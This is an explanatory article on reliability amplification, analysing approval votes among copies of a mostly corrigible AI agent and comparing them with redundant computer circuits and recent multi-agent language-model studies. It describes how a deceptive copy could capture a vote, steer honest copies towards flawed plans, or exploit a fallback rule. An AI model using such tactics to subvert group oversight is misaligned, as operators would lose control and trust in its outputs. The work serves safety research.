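# Reliability amplification for corrigible AI agents

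## Corrigible agents, small failure rates and why combining agents raises them

Reliability amplification is the problem of combining several copies of an AI agent that almost always behaves well into a system that misbehaves much less often than any one copy. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed it in an October 2016 blog post. He was looking for ways to build a powerful AI system out of many calls to a weaker one, but every extra call is another chance for something to go badly wrong. Repeating this construction a few times can turn a rare fault in the weak agent into a near certainty in the strong one. Christiano thought that this could make the approach unworkable unless some form of redundancy corrected the faults along the way.

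### Corrigibility, and what counts as failing at it

Here, an agent behaves well if it is corrigible in the sense defined in Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible agent helps its operators work out whether they built the right system and correct whatever they got wrong. It keeps them informed so that its behaviour does not surprise them unpleasantly, and it leaves them in effective control of their resources. It also helps them clarify what they want and make sure that their AI systems continue to do all of this.

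This is a broad use of the word. Christiano credits the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles, and notes that people have often discussed corrigibility in connection with narrower behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. On his account, an agent that attends to its operator's present wishes needs no special machinery for this. It turns off when the operator presses the button because that is what the operator wants at that moment.

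An agent can be corrigible and still be wrong. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants and merely has a false belief. Knowing more would make the assistant better at its job without making it more aligned. He also allows that an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI by accident. An agent could be aligned in this sense without being corrigible, since it might serve its operator's long-term values by temporarily taking power away from the operator. But the distinction between motive and competence applies to both alignment and corrigibility.

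A failure is an output on which the agent stops behaving corrigibly, for example by deceiving the operator or acting to prevent a correction. An honest wrong answer is not a failure, but the two can look the same from outside. An assistant who mistakenly thinks the operator wants apples buys the same apples as one who knows the operator wants oranges. Marking answers right or wrong is therefore not enough to count failures.

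Christiano uses himself as an example of this kind of failure. If many copies of him worked together on a problem, he would expect each to make an honest effort and help the group notice its mistakes. But perhaps on one day in a million, he would have an irresistible urge to see the world burn. A single copy would have such a day about once every 2,700 years, but among a thousand copies it would happen about once every thousand days, or a little under three years. Reliability amplification would combine such copies into an ensemble that becomes destructive far more rarely than any of them alone, say on one day in a billion.

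The urge in this picture is all or nothing. Real agents might go wrong by degrees, but Christiano sets that possibility aside because he thinks corrigibility tends to repair itself. A corrigible agent with a slightly distorted idea of its operator's preferences knows that the operator would like the distortion to shrink, and it helps to shrink it. Small errors therefore fade, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a basin. Only a jump out of the basin does lasting harm, so he can treat failures as discrete events and count them.

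He admits that the argument is "not at all formal" and that some small changes to a mind would surely push it out of the basin. He also grants that an agent which has to learn corrigibility may learn it unreliably, in which case the basin doesn't protect against the failures at issue. A later essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about engineers who test a design, understand its faults and fix them. If that is right, small errors shrink only where somebody finds them. The rest may persist or grow, and a count of discrete failures will then understate the problem.

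### The failure model

To make "almost always" precise, Christiano works with policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does given what it has observed. Since chance plays a part in how an agent behaves, he represents the agent by a probability distribution over policies, and one can think of each fresh copy as a draw from it. He calls a policy benign if, roughly, it is not optimising against its operator. (In 2017 he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along, rather than benignity, so the two words do the same work in this problem.)

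A distribution is benign if it yields only benign policies. A distribution A is ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some benign distribution B is at most ε.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Imagine two machines that each hand out a policy at random, and take any yes-or-no question about the policy that comes out: is it this one, does it ever lie, would it sabotage a colleague? Each machine has its own probability of producing a "yes". The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities over all possible questions:

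TV(A, B) = max over events E of |A(E) − B(E)|

This measure is useful because it covers every kind of misbehaviour at once. A benign distribution produces a saboteur with probability zero, so if A is within ε of a benign distribution, A produces a saboteur with probability at most ε. The same bound holds for any other kind of bad policy, including kinds that nobody listed in advance.

An equivalent model that is easier to work with treats the agent as running a benign policy with probability 1−ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. If A and B are at distance ε, they share 1−ε of their probability, so a policy drawn from A falls in the shared part with probability 1−ε. It is then benign, because B contains only benign policies. With probability ε, the policy falls in the remainder, about which the definition guarantees nothing, so the model cautiously assumes that it is adversarial and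 may choose whatever output does the most damage.

In this model, a benign policy must be benign on every input, so whether a copy fails depends on the random toss and not on the question it is asked. The agent's failure rate, ε, is the probability that one call to it fails, averaged over inputs. Here that probability is the same for every input. Agents that reliably fail on particular questions are a different problem and need different schemes.

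### Building strong agents out of weak ones

These failures would matter little if people called an agent once and kept ε tiny. But Christiano proposed making agents stronger through capability amplification, which builds a slower, more capable system out of many calls to a weaker agent. For instance, a person might have an hour to think about a question and consult an AI assistant thousands of times in that time. The person and the assistants together should reach better decisions than one assistant alone, but they would use thousands of times as much computation.

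OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers that is too large for one person to manage in every detail. A person can still split the task into smaller questions about what attacks could hit the servers, what attacks could hit the routers, and how the two might interact. Splitting these further eventually produces questions that anyone with the right training can answer at a glance, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. Separate copies of the agent answer the small questions, and their answers are combined in stages to answer the large one.

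Such a system takes a lot of computation to run, so distillation trains a single fast agent to reproduce what the slow combined system does. The fast agent then becomes the building block for another round of capability amplification. Alternating these two steps is called iterated amplification. In OpenAI's version, humans first demonstrate the smallest tasks, and the AI system learns from the demonstrations. Humans then break somewhat larger tasks into pieces that the system can already solve. The combined solutions become training data for doing the larger tasks directly, and the process repeats with still larger tasks.

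OpenAI tried this on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm in place of the human. The system never saw the correct answers but did about as well as one trained on them. This is some evidence that the loop can learn, but it is irrelevant to ε because a shortest-path problem has no operator for an agent to deceive.

In a critique published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky objected that he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme works, and that an answer to one of his worries tended to make another worse. For example, more calls make the combined system more capable but also more likely to contain an agent that isn't corrigible.

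### How the failure rate grows

Suppose that a combined answer draws on N calls, that each call fails with probability ε independently of the others, and that a single failure spoils the whole. The answer is sound only if all N calls are sound, which happens with probability (1−ε)^N. The combined system therefore fails with probability

1 − (1−ε)^N

When Nε is small, this probability is approximately Nε. For ten calls to an agent that fails 1% of the time, 0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904, so the combination fails 9.6% of the time, close to the approximation of 10%. Nε is also an upper bound, whether or not the failures are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities.

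If distillation is perfect, the new fast agent copies the combined system exactly, including its failures, so the second round starts from a failure rate of 9.6% rather than 1%. After k rounds, each answer in effect depends on N^k calls to the original agent, and the failure rate is 1 − (1−ε)^(N^k). The table covers two agents over three rounds, with N = 10.

| Rounds | Original calls behind one answer | Failure rate, starting from 10⁻² | Failure rate, starting from 10⁻⁶ |
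|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |

The first agent is useless after two rounds, when its failure rate is 63%, and almost certain to fail after three. The second agent fails far less often, but its failure rate has still risen a thousandfold, from one in a million answers to one in a thousand. After three more rounds, it also reaches 63%.

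When each round combines ten calls, the failure rate reaches 63% after k rounds, where 10^k equals 1/ε, so making the original agent ten times more reliable delays this by only one round. Combining more calls per round makes it happen sooner. With a thousand calls per round, which is closer to the case of a person who consults an assistant thousands of times in an hour, the one-in-a-million agent reaches 63% after two rounds. Christiano noted that the failure probability could soon approach 1 even if it began exponentially small.

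The harshest assumption in this calculation is that one failure makes the whole system fail. This would be too pessimistic for honest mistakes. If a copy accidentally misreads a log line, the error may not affect the final answer, and a copy further up may well notice the inconsistency. An adversarial copy that knows the line shows a break-in can report that all is well and word the report to satisfy whoever reads it next. The calculation assumes that this deception always succeeds.

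If only a share s of failures gets through to the final answer, sε replaces ε in the formula. With s at one half, ten calls at 1% give 4.9% instead of 9.6%, still nearly five times the rate of a single call. Each round multiplies a small failure rate by about sN, so the rate stops growing only when s is no more than 1/N. To keep the rate from growing, a group of ten would have to neutralise nine failures out of ten, and a group of a thousand would have to neutralise 999 out of a thousand. It seems optimistic to expect that from a system that wasn't designed to catch saboteurs.

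Another reason for caution about the table is that it holds the original agent's behaviour fixed while capability grows. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that seemed corrigible while weaker than humans might develop extreme behaviour when it reconsidered the same principles after becoming more intelligent. Christiano replied in *Corrigibility* that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle it re-examines. If Yudkowsky is right, there would be new failures in addition to those that combining agents multiplies, and the figures above would be too low.

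### The question for redundancy

Computer engineers faced a similar problem long ago. A large computation consists of a vast number of small steps, any of which may go wrong, so by the arithmetic above it should almost never finish correctly. The solution is to run each step three times and take the majority result, which is wrong only if at least two of the three runs go wrong. If errors are independent and occur at rate ε, this happens with probability of about 3ε², so tripling the computation reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. Repeating the process can make the error rate arbitrarily low.

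Christiano asked whether something similar can work for agents. Given a distribution A that is ε-close to benign, with ε much smaller than 1, can we build a system A⁺ of similar capability that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε? The builder may call A as often as needed within a limit such as a day of running time. A majority vote among copies, the obvious candidate, works in a computer because every sound run produces the same correct result. Agents can produce different good results. Three honest people defending the same network may well propose three different good plans, leaving no majority.

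## A vote among three agents on a single decision

Christiano proposed letting agents vote for plans other than their own. Three people who each prefer their own plan for defending the network may still agree that all three plans are acceptable. An approval vote can capture this agreement because each voter may support as many options as they like. Christiano saw this as the one natural approach to the problem and wasn't sure what else he would try if no version of it worked.

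He starts with a single decision and leaves sequences of decisions for later. As before, the failure rate ε is the same for every input, and copies fail independently of one another. Voting can raise the failure rate on inputs that reliably make the agent fail.

### The procedure

Suppose somebody notices strange traffic on the network and has to decide how to respond. The builder draws three fresh copies of the agent, A, B and C, and gives each the same information. The copies talk for a while, and then each proposes one action. A might propose disconnecting a server, B changing its passwords, and C watching the traffic for another hour. Each copy then marks every proposal it approves of, including its own. A short program counts the marks and picks at random among the proposals with the most.

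When all three copies are good, all three proposals are good, so it makes no difference which one wins. When two copies are bad, they can approve each other's proposals and reject the good one. Each bad proposal then has at least two approvals, while the good one has at most one, so the group does something bad.

That leaves the case of exactly one bad copy. Suppose C is bad and approves only its own proposal. The result then depends on how A and B vote.

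| How A and B vote | Approvals for A's, B's and C's proposals | Chance that C's proposal wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve the two good proposals and reject C's | 2, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Each approves only its own proposal | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| Both approve the two good proposals, and one also approves C's | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3 |
| Both approve all three proposals | 2, 2, 3 | 1 |

In the second row, A and B both reject C's bad proposal, but their standards are so strict that they also reject each other's good ones. The random tie-break then gives C's proposal a one-in-three chance of winning. Good copies therefore need to recognise good proposals as well as bad ones.

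Christiano added this vote to ALBA, his published code for an iterated scheme, where it runs just before the step that combines many agents. He then moved one item in the project's list of known problems from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

### How often the group fails

Each copy is bad with probability ε. Exactly one of the three is bad with probability 3ε(1−ε)², where the factor of 3 counts the choices of bad copy. Exactly two are bad with probability 3ε²(1−ε), and all three are bad with probability ε³. The probability that at least two are bad is therefore 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

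Let the capture probability, q, be the probability that the group adopts a bad action when exactly one member is bad. If two or more bad members always get their way, the group fails with probability

3qε(1−ε)² + 3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 3qε + 3ε²

The approximation on the right is slightly too high for every q, so it errs on the side of caution.

If an agent fails 1% of the time, about 2.9% of groups of three contain exactly one bad copy, and only 0.03% contain more. The group fails 0.03% of the time if a lone bad copy never determines the outcome, and 0.32% of the time if it does so in one case out of ten. If a lone bad copy always determines the outcome, the group fails 2.97% of the time, as would any other combination of three calls in which one failure causes the whole to fail. This is worse than the 1% failure rate of a single agent without a vote.

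The vote gains nothing when q = 1/3. A group of three is about three times as likely to contain a bad copy as a single copy is to be bad, so stopping two thirds of the bad copies leaves the failure rate about the same as a single copy's. Picking one of the three proposals at random would do about as well. The vote is slightly worse by the exact formula, which gives a failure rate of 1.01% for an agent that fails 1% of the time, because under the formula two bad copies always win, whereas a random pick would sometimes choose the one good proposal.

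For smaller values of q, the vote makes failures rarer by a factor of about 1/(3q + 3ε). If q is 0.1, this factor is about 3 for the agent that fails 1% of the time and 3.3 for one that fails one time in a million. It can't exceed 1/(3q), however reliable the original agent is. The reduction is linear, so making the agent ten times as reliable makes the group about ten times as reliable. The reduction is quadratic, from ε to about 3ε², only if q = 0. The factor is then about 33 for the first agent and 333,000 for the second, and making the agent ten times as reliable makes the group about a hundred times as reliable.

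To see when the vote helps at all, compare 3qε + 3ε² with ε. Dividing both by ε shows that the group is better than a single copy if 3q + 3ε < 1, or

ε < (1 − 3q)/3

With q at 0.1, for example, the vote helps an agent that fails up to 23% of the time. This threshold is cautious because the approximation behind it overstates the group's failure rate. The exact threshold is (1 − 3q)/(2 − 3q), which is 41% here.

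An agent that is almost always corrigible is far below either limit unless q is extremely close to 1/3. If the agent fails one time in a million, q only has to be about a millionth below 1/3 for the vote to help. The size of the benefit then depends almost entirely on q, and therefore on how well the good copies recognise each other and each other's proposals.

### Repeating the vote

Christiano hoped that any real advantage over chance would be enough, because repeating the vote could turn a small reduction into a large one. The builder forms three groups of three, has each group choose a proposal by vote, and then treats the groups as three agents in a second vote. A third round needs three groups of nine, and k rounds use 3^k copies.

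If ε_k is the failure rate after k rounds, the rate after the next round is about 3qε_k + 3ε_k². When failures are much rarer than captures, the second term is negligible and each round multiplies the failure rate by about 3q, so after k rounds it is about (3q)^k times the original rate. When q = 0, only the second term remains, so the rate goes from ε to 3ε² after one round and 27ε⁴ after two, with the exponent doubling each round.

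In Christiano's example of copies of himself, the aim was to reduce the rate of destructive days from one in a million to one in a billion. The table shows how many copies this takes for several values of q.

| Capture probability, q | Reduction per round | Rounds | Copies | Failure rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333,000-fold | 1 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01 | 33-fold | 2 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
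| 0.1 | 3.3-fold | 6 | 729 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 1.7-fold | 14 | 4.8 million | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.3 | 1.1-fold | 66 | 3 × 10³¹ | 10 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Christiano is right that any advantage over chance is enough in principle, but at q = 0.3, where the good copies do only slightly better than chance, the number of copies needed is impractically large. Even going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.1 raises the number from nine to several hundred. At q = 1/9, each round triples the number of copies and cuts the failure rate to a third. Above that value, each round still triples the copies but reduces the failure rate by less than a factor of three.

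Three copies would be enough to reduce the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion only if q were below about 1 in 3,000. That is hard to achieve when one copy is trying to deceive the other two.

The table also assumes that q stays the same in every round, but it may change because the voters in the second round are groups, whose members have to agree on what to say to the other groups before they can agree on a proposal. Each round multiplies the failure rate by three times its own q, so a first round with q = 0.1 would cut the rate to 30% of the original, and a second with q = 0.4 would raise it again to 36%. Each contribution to the conversation between groups may also require a discussion inside a group, so the number of calls to the agent can be much larger than the number of copies.

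A builder with nine copies could instead hold a single vote among all of them. If a bad minority never wins, two rounds of three fail only when at least two of the three groups contain at least two bad copies each, which has a probability of about 27ε⁴. The single vote fails only when at least five copies are bad, which has a probability of about 126ε⁵. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, the single vote would fail about a twentieth as often. But this comparison assumes that up to four bad copies can't mislead the rest. A builder who knows how often one bad copy misleads a group of three still doesn't know how often two or three could mislead a group of nine.

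### Voting among unreliable machines

The case q = 0 corresponds to triple modular redundancy, a computer design in which three identical circuits do the same work and a voting circuit outputs the majority digit, 0 or 1. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) studies this design for space and military computers that nobody could repair while they were running. If each circuit works with probability R and the voting circuit never fails, the whole system works with probability 3R² − 2R³. Substituting R = 1 − ε gives a failure probability of 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as the formula for agents when q = 0.

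A single faulty circuit can't change the result of this vote, because it has no influence on the other two. Agents lose this guarantee once they discuss their proposals. The discussion is meant to help good copies recognise good plans, but it also lets a bad copy persuade them to support a bad one.

Lyons and Vanderkulk also pointed out that triplication is no use when a circuit works less than half the time. This agrees with the exact threshold for agents, which is 1/2 when q = 0.

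Ten years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, had considered a harder case, in which the voting component is as unreliable as the rest of the machine. (These were lectures at the California Institute of Technology, which appeared in print in 1956.) Suppose that each of the three inputs to a vote is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and that the voting component malfunctions with probability v and then outputs the wrong digit. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component malfunctions. Adding these probabilities gives

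v + (1 − 2v)(3η² − 2η³)

The factor is 1 − 2v because a malfunction sometimes helps. With only two possible outputs, flipping a wrong answer makes it right.

Von Neumann then asked what happens when the results of such votes become the inputs of further votes. If v is below 1/6 and the original inputs are right more than half the time, the error rate settles at about v + 3v². For instance, components that malfunction 8% of the time can hold the error rate at roughly 10%. If v is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 1/2.

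The limit of 1/6 comes from inputs that are only slightly better than coin tosses. A perfect three-way vote increases their small advantage by a factor of 3/2, and the voting component's own errors multiply the advantage by 1 − 2v. The advantage therefore grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2v) > 1, which requires v < 1/6.

This assumes that all three inputs are supposed to carry the same digit. Components that compute combine signals that are supposed to differ, so they pass errors on instead of outvoting them. Von Neumann alternated computing and voting to protect an arbitrary machine. His proof that this works required components that malfunction less than 0.73% of the time, and keeping the final error rate down to 2% required a malfunction rate of 0.41%.

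The true limit is much higher. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with a 1991 proof that 1/6 is the exact limit for components with three inputs, if each intermediate result feeds into only one later component. A builder can compute any function reliably below that limit, but cannot do so for some functions at or above it. Evans and Schulman extended the result to any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit is 7/30, or about 23%, and it approaches one half as the number of inputs grows.

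The condition ε < (1 − 3q)/3 applies to the agents that make the proposals, and von Neumann's threshold of 1/6 applies to whatever counts the votes. An ordinary program can count three sets of approvals far more reliably than von Neumann's threshold requires, so this threshold is unlikely to limit a group of agents.

The number of components in von Neumann's method is a closer parallel. It roughly tripled with each extra step in the longest chain of a computation, so a chain of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he said was more than the number of electrons in the universe. Repeated votes among agents have the same weakness when q is large, because they then need many rounds and each round triples the number of copies.

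### A voting step that can fail

However many copies a machine contains, its answer comes out of one last component. Von Neumann observed that the machine can't be more reliable than that component. Likewise, the agents' vote can't be more reliable than the program that counts the votes and passes on the winner.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put this into a formula for systems of several language models. If the voting step fails with probability θ_V, and the voters lead it to a wrong answer with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

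θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

Adding voters or using better ones can reduce Φ but not θ_V. Unlike von Neumann's formula, this one treats every failure of the voting step as a system failure, because changing a wrong answer rarely produces the right one when there are many possible answers.

The researchers applied the formula to a program that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. Three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each read an image of the chemical's page in a European Union database and listed the hazard codes on it. The program kept every code that a majority reported. The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, and they counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right codes.

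No model made a mistake on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 attempts, while Gemini failed in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote returned a wrong answer only once. Tunctürk and colleagues estimated from the models' separate records that the vote would fail on 3.6–6.2% of requests, assuming a 0.1% failure rate for the voting step. That is better than the estimates for Gemini (8.2–12.6%) and Qwen (34–38%), but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini's (0.05–3.6%), because two weak models that fail together can outvote a strong one. Christiano's scheme avoids this problem by using copies of the same agent, which all have the same failure rate.

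Increasing the assumed failure rate of the voting step to 5% raised the estimate for the vote to 8.3–10.8%. This removed most of the advantage over Gemini, and no additional model could have brought the figure below 5%. The study tested only nine substances, and its ranges don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The models' mistakes were also unintentional, so the results don't show how a vote would fare against an agent that tries to capture it. But the 5% floor follows from the formula alone, so it would also apply in a larger study.

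The vote gave one wrong answer, after a server error left the system without Gemini's answer. The system then fell back on a rule that required the two remaining models to agree. One of them omitted a code, so the final answer omitted it too.

A careless fallback could do more damage in a vote among agents. Suppose one copy's reply never arrives and the program continues with the other two. If one of these is bad, each approves its own proposal and rejects the other, so the random tie-break picks the bad proposal half the time. Overall, two copies fail with probability ε, the same as one copy. If a share f of all votes loses a copy, the group's failure rate is therefore at least fε. To reduce the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion, f would have to be less than one in a thousand, even with q = 0. Drawing a replacement copy or taking no action would avoid the problem.

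In the agents' version of the formula, 3qε + 3ε² takes the place of Φ. Writing v for the failure probability of the voting step, the group fails with probability of about

v + 3qε + 3ε²

To reach one failure in a billion, v has to be below one in a billion. This is at least conceivable if a simple program counts the approvals. If a fourth copy of the agent instead read the discussion and announced the winner, v would equal ε, and the group could never be more reliable than a single copy.

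Many counting errors would do no harm, though, because a miscount among three good proposals still picks a good one. A fault contributes to v only if it can produce a bad action from three good proposals, for example by garbling the winner or letting an intruder replace it. Tampering with the count by a bad copy belongs in q, because it is one way a bad copy can capture the group.

Repeating the vote doesn't lower this floor, because each round adds another chance for the voting step to fail. With many rounds, the failure rate settles at about v/(1 − 3q). If q is 0.1, this is 1.4 times v, so reaching the target of one in a billion requires v to be below 0.7 in a billion. If v is 0.5 in a billion, reaching the target takes 2,187 copies instead of 729. If q is 0.3, the failure rate settles at ten times v.

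Engineers can partly overcome the floor by making the voting step redundant as well. Lyons and Vanderkulk gave each of the three circuits in the next stage its own voting circuit, so that one faulty voting circuit spoils only one of three inputs. They then calculated how often to vote, using the example of a computer with a 37% chance of completing its task without redundancy and voting circuits that work with probability 0.999. Dividing the computer into 67 modules, with votes between them, raised its chance of success to 95%. About 1,000 modules gave the best result, 98.8%. Beyond that, failures of the voting circuits outweighed the benefits of more votes, and the chance of success eventually fell towards zero. At the best size, a module was about as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that fed it. If the same holds for agents, voting on every tiny step would be a mistake unless the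 voting is extremely reliable.

Von Neumann went further and replaced the single output with a bundle of many wires for each signal. If at least 93% of the wires are active, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are, it means no. Voting components pull each bundle back towards one of these extremes, so a few faulty components can't change its meaning. As long as components malfunction less than about 1.07% of the time, larger bundles can make errors as rare as the builder likes. For a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each malfunction 0.5% of the time, limiting errors to one every eight hours would require bundles of about 14,000 wires, which von Neumann considered impractical with the technology of his day.

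A group of agents could keep its conclusions in many copies in the same way, but only until it acts. Somebody or something then has to disconnect the server or leave it running, and a fault at that point can lead to the wrong action no matter how many copies were correct.

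## What the agents must be able to do for the vote to work

If the counting program is sound, the value of the vote depends mostly on q, the chance that one bad copy controls the result despite two good ones. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano wrote that reliability amplification was probably possible, because even a large ensemble is very unlikely to contain more than one incorrigible member. If each of a thousand copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, two or more will be bad in only about one in two million cases.

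To beat a lone saboteur, the good copies have to recognise each other's good proposals, share their plans and roughly match the saboteur's ability. All this takes time they could otherwise spend on the problem.

### Recognising good proposals

Christiano gives a counterexample in which voting achieves nothing. An agent picks at random among 100 possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad, so it fails 1% of the time. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other, each copy supports its own answer and rejects the rest, and the random tie-break still picks the bad one 1% of the time. Adding copies doesn't help, because even with a million of them, each answer gets about ten thousand votes and the bad one is as likely as any other to come out slightly ahead.

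A larger vote can even do harm. Suppose there are 999 good answers instead of 99, and the agent still gives the one bad answer 1% of the time. Each good answer then comes up about 0.1% of the time, so the bad answer is about ten times as common as any other. If ten thousand copies vote, the bad answer will almost always win, even though 99% of the copies give good answers.

*Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) distinguishes between redundant programs that agree and programs that are correct. When only a few outputs are possible, faulty programs can agree on a wrong one by chance. Agents with many good plans to choose from have the opposite problem, because they can all choose good plans and still disagree.

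In an approval vote, the copies only have to recognise good plans. To see how well they must do this, suppose that each good copy approves the other's good proposal with probability g and the bad proposal with probability b, independently each time. The bad copy approves only its own proposal. Adding up the ways in which the bad proposal can win gives

q = (1−b)²(1−g)²/3 + 2b(1−b)(1 − g + g²/3) + b²

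The three terms cover the cases in which the bad copy fools neither, one or both of the good copies.

| Approve a good proposal (g) | Approve the bad proposal (b) | q | Group's failure rate, relative to a single copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.43 | 1.29 |

With approval voting, a slight advantage in recognising good proposals isn't enough to reduce failures. In the last row, the good copies do better than chance at telling good proposals from bad ones, but the vote makes failures more common because the bad copy never approves another copy's proposal, while the good copies sometimes approve the bad one.

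A different rule would make even a slight advantage count. Each copy has to support exactly one proposal other than its own, and the program chooses at random for any copy that refuses. If a good copy prefers the other good proposal to the bad one with probability a, then

q = (1−a)(1 − 2a/3)

This is exactly 1/3 when a is one half, and it falls as soon as a rises above that. At 60%, q is 0.24.

### Carrying a plan across many decisions

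Most tasks require more than one decision. Christiano pointed out that holding a new vote at every step can commit the group to a single agent.

Suppose three copies have a week to rebuild a company's network after a break-in. A wants to restore every server from backups, B wants to clean the machines one at a time, and C wants to move everything to new hardware. All three plans are good, but each depends on details that only the copy proposing it has worked out, such as which backups are older than the break-in. A's first step wins the vote, and the group wipes the main servers. B can no longer use its plan because the machines it wanted to clean are empty. B and C can now either follow A's advice or guess. If A then fails and recommends a backup that contains the intruder's software, B and C have no way of knowing.

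A copy that is bad from the start can exploit this. Suppose C is bad but proposes an excellent first step. A and B judge honestly and approve all three proposals, while C approves only its own, so C wins by three approvals to two. From then on, only C knows how to continue the project. About 3ε of groups contain a bad copy, so a bad copy ends up in control of the project about three times as often as if one copy had worked alone.

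Christiano concluded that the agents need a stronger ability. For any private state that one agent could generate, such as a plan or a vision of the finished work, the group must be able to develop a "consensus" state that serves the same function. In the example, before anybody wiped a server, the copies would agree on a written plan that listed the clean backups and gave the reasons for each step. Each copy would have to understand the plan well enough to carry on without the others. If A later recommended an infected backup, B and C would notice that this contradicted the plan and continue without A.

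This is a lot to ask. Skilled people often rely on hunches they can't write down, and a group that acts only on what every member understands may have to pass over the best plan. A bad copy may also help write the shared plan.

Christiano would accept a weaker condition, in which only two of the agents share a state and the third can judge between them if they disagree. Suppose A and B share the plan. If C is bad, A and B can ignore it and continue. If A or B is bad, which happens in about 2ε of groups, C has to decide which of them to believe without fully understanding the plan. If C guesses at random, it is wrong half the time, so the failure rate is about ε, the same as a single copy's. If C is right 90% of the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.2ε.

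Language models can fail to agree on a shared choice even when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of these numbers within 50 rounds. In 600 runs with no saboteurs, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present, though none were, cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

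Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. The groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. Both models are small, and stronger ones may do much better. The saboteurs were also trying to prevent agreement rather than win support for a harmful plan, so the experiment is better evidence about stalling than about q. Stalling is harmless only if the group can safely do nothing, which it can't while an intruder is still in the network.

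In classical theory, three agents also can't guarantee agreement if one of them is bad. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to language models an old result that N agents, B of them bad, can guarantee agreement only if N is at least 3B + 1, so one bad agent requires a group of at least four. This limit arises because a bad agent can tell its colleagues different things, so a builder can avoid it with a program that shows every message to everyone. But according to the same paper, language-model agents can fail to agree even in groups that satisfy the condition, so a large enough group doesn't ensure a shared plan.

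### An opponent of similar ability

Christiano also assumes that all the agents have roughly the same abilities. His extreme case is an agent that is usually a friendly human but, with probability ε, is a malicious superintelligence. In a group of two humans and a superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence over the outcome than either human, even when it was wrong. He suspects that any other scheme would also need this assumption.

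A bad copy that is more capable than the others can do damage even if its own proposal never wins. Suppose A and B approve each other's proposals, so that each proposal has two approvals. C, the bad copy, can't win, but it can decide which of the other two proposals wins by approving it. If C sees a flaw in A's plan that neither A nor B would notice, it approves A's plan, and the flawed plan wins.

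If each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that at least one of three copies is bad is about 3ε. A bad copy can therefore influence the choice about three times as often as a single agent would be bad, although it has less power each time.

This power is small in a single decision. If one good plan in a thousand has a hidden flaw of this kind, a random choice between two plans picks a flawed one 0.1% of the time, and C can raise this to about 0.2%. But the effect adds up over many decisions. Thirty choices between two options give 2³⁰ possible paths, or about a billion, so C could steer the group towards an outcome that random choices would almost never produce, even though A and B had approved every step.

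If C is no smarter than the others, A and B can counter this by working out which of their plans is better and supporting only that one, but not when the difference is too subtle for them. It would help a little if the program picked at random among all proposals with at least two approvals, because a third approval would then make no difference. In the network example, this would also cut C's chance of taking over the project from certainty to one in three, which would bring the overall risk back down to about ε. But C could still influence A and B through the discussion.

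Copies of one model should have similar abilities because they had the same training. But they may still be unevenly matched if sabotage is easier than detection.

### Time spent arguing

Running a calculation on three computers at once takes three times the computing power, but it can be done without taking longer. But agents that vote also have to argue for their own proposals and criticise the others, which leaves each agent less time to think about what to do. Christiano wasn't sure whether anything could offset this loss.

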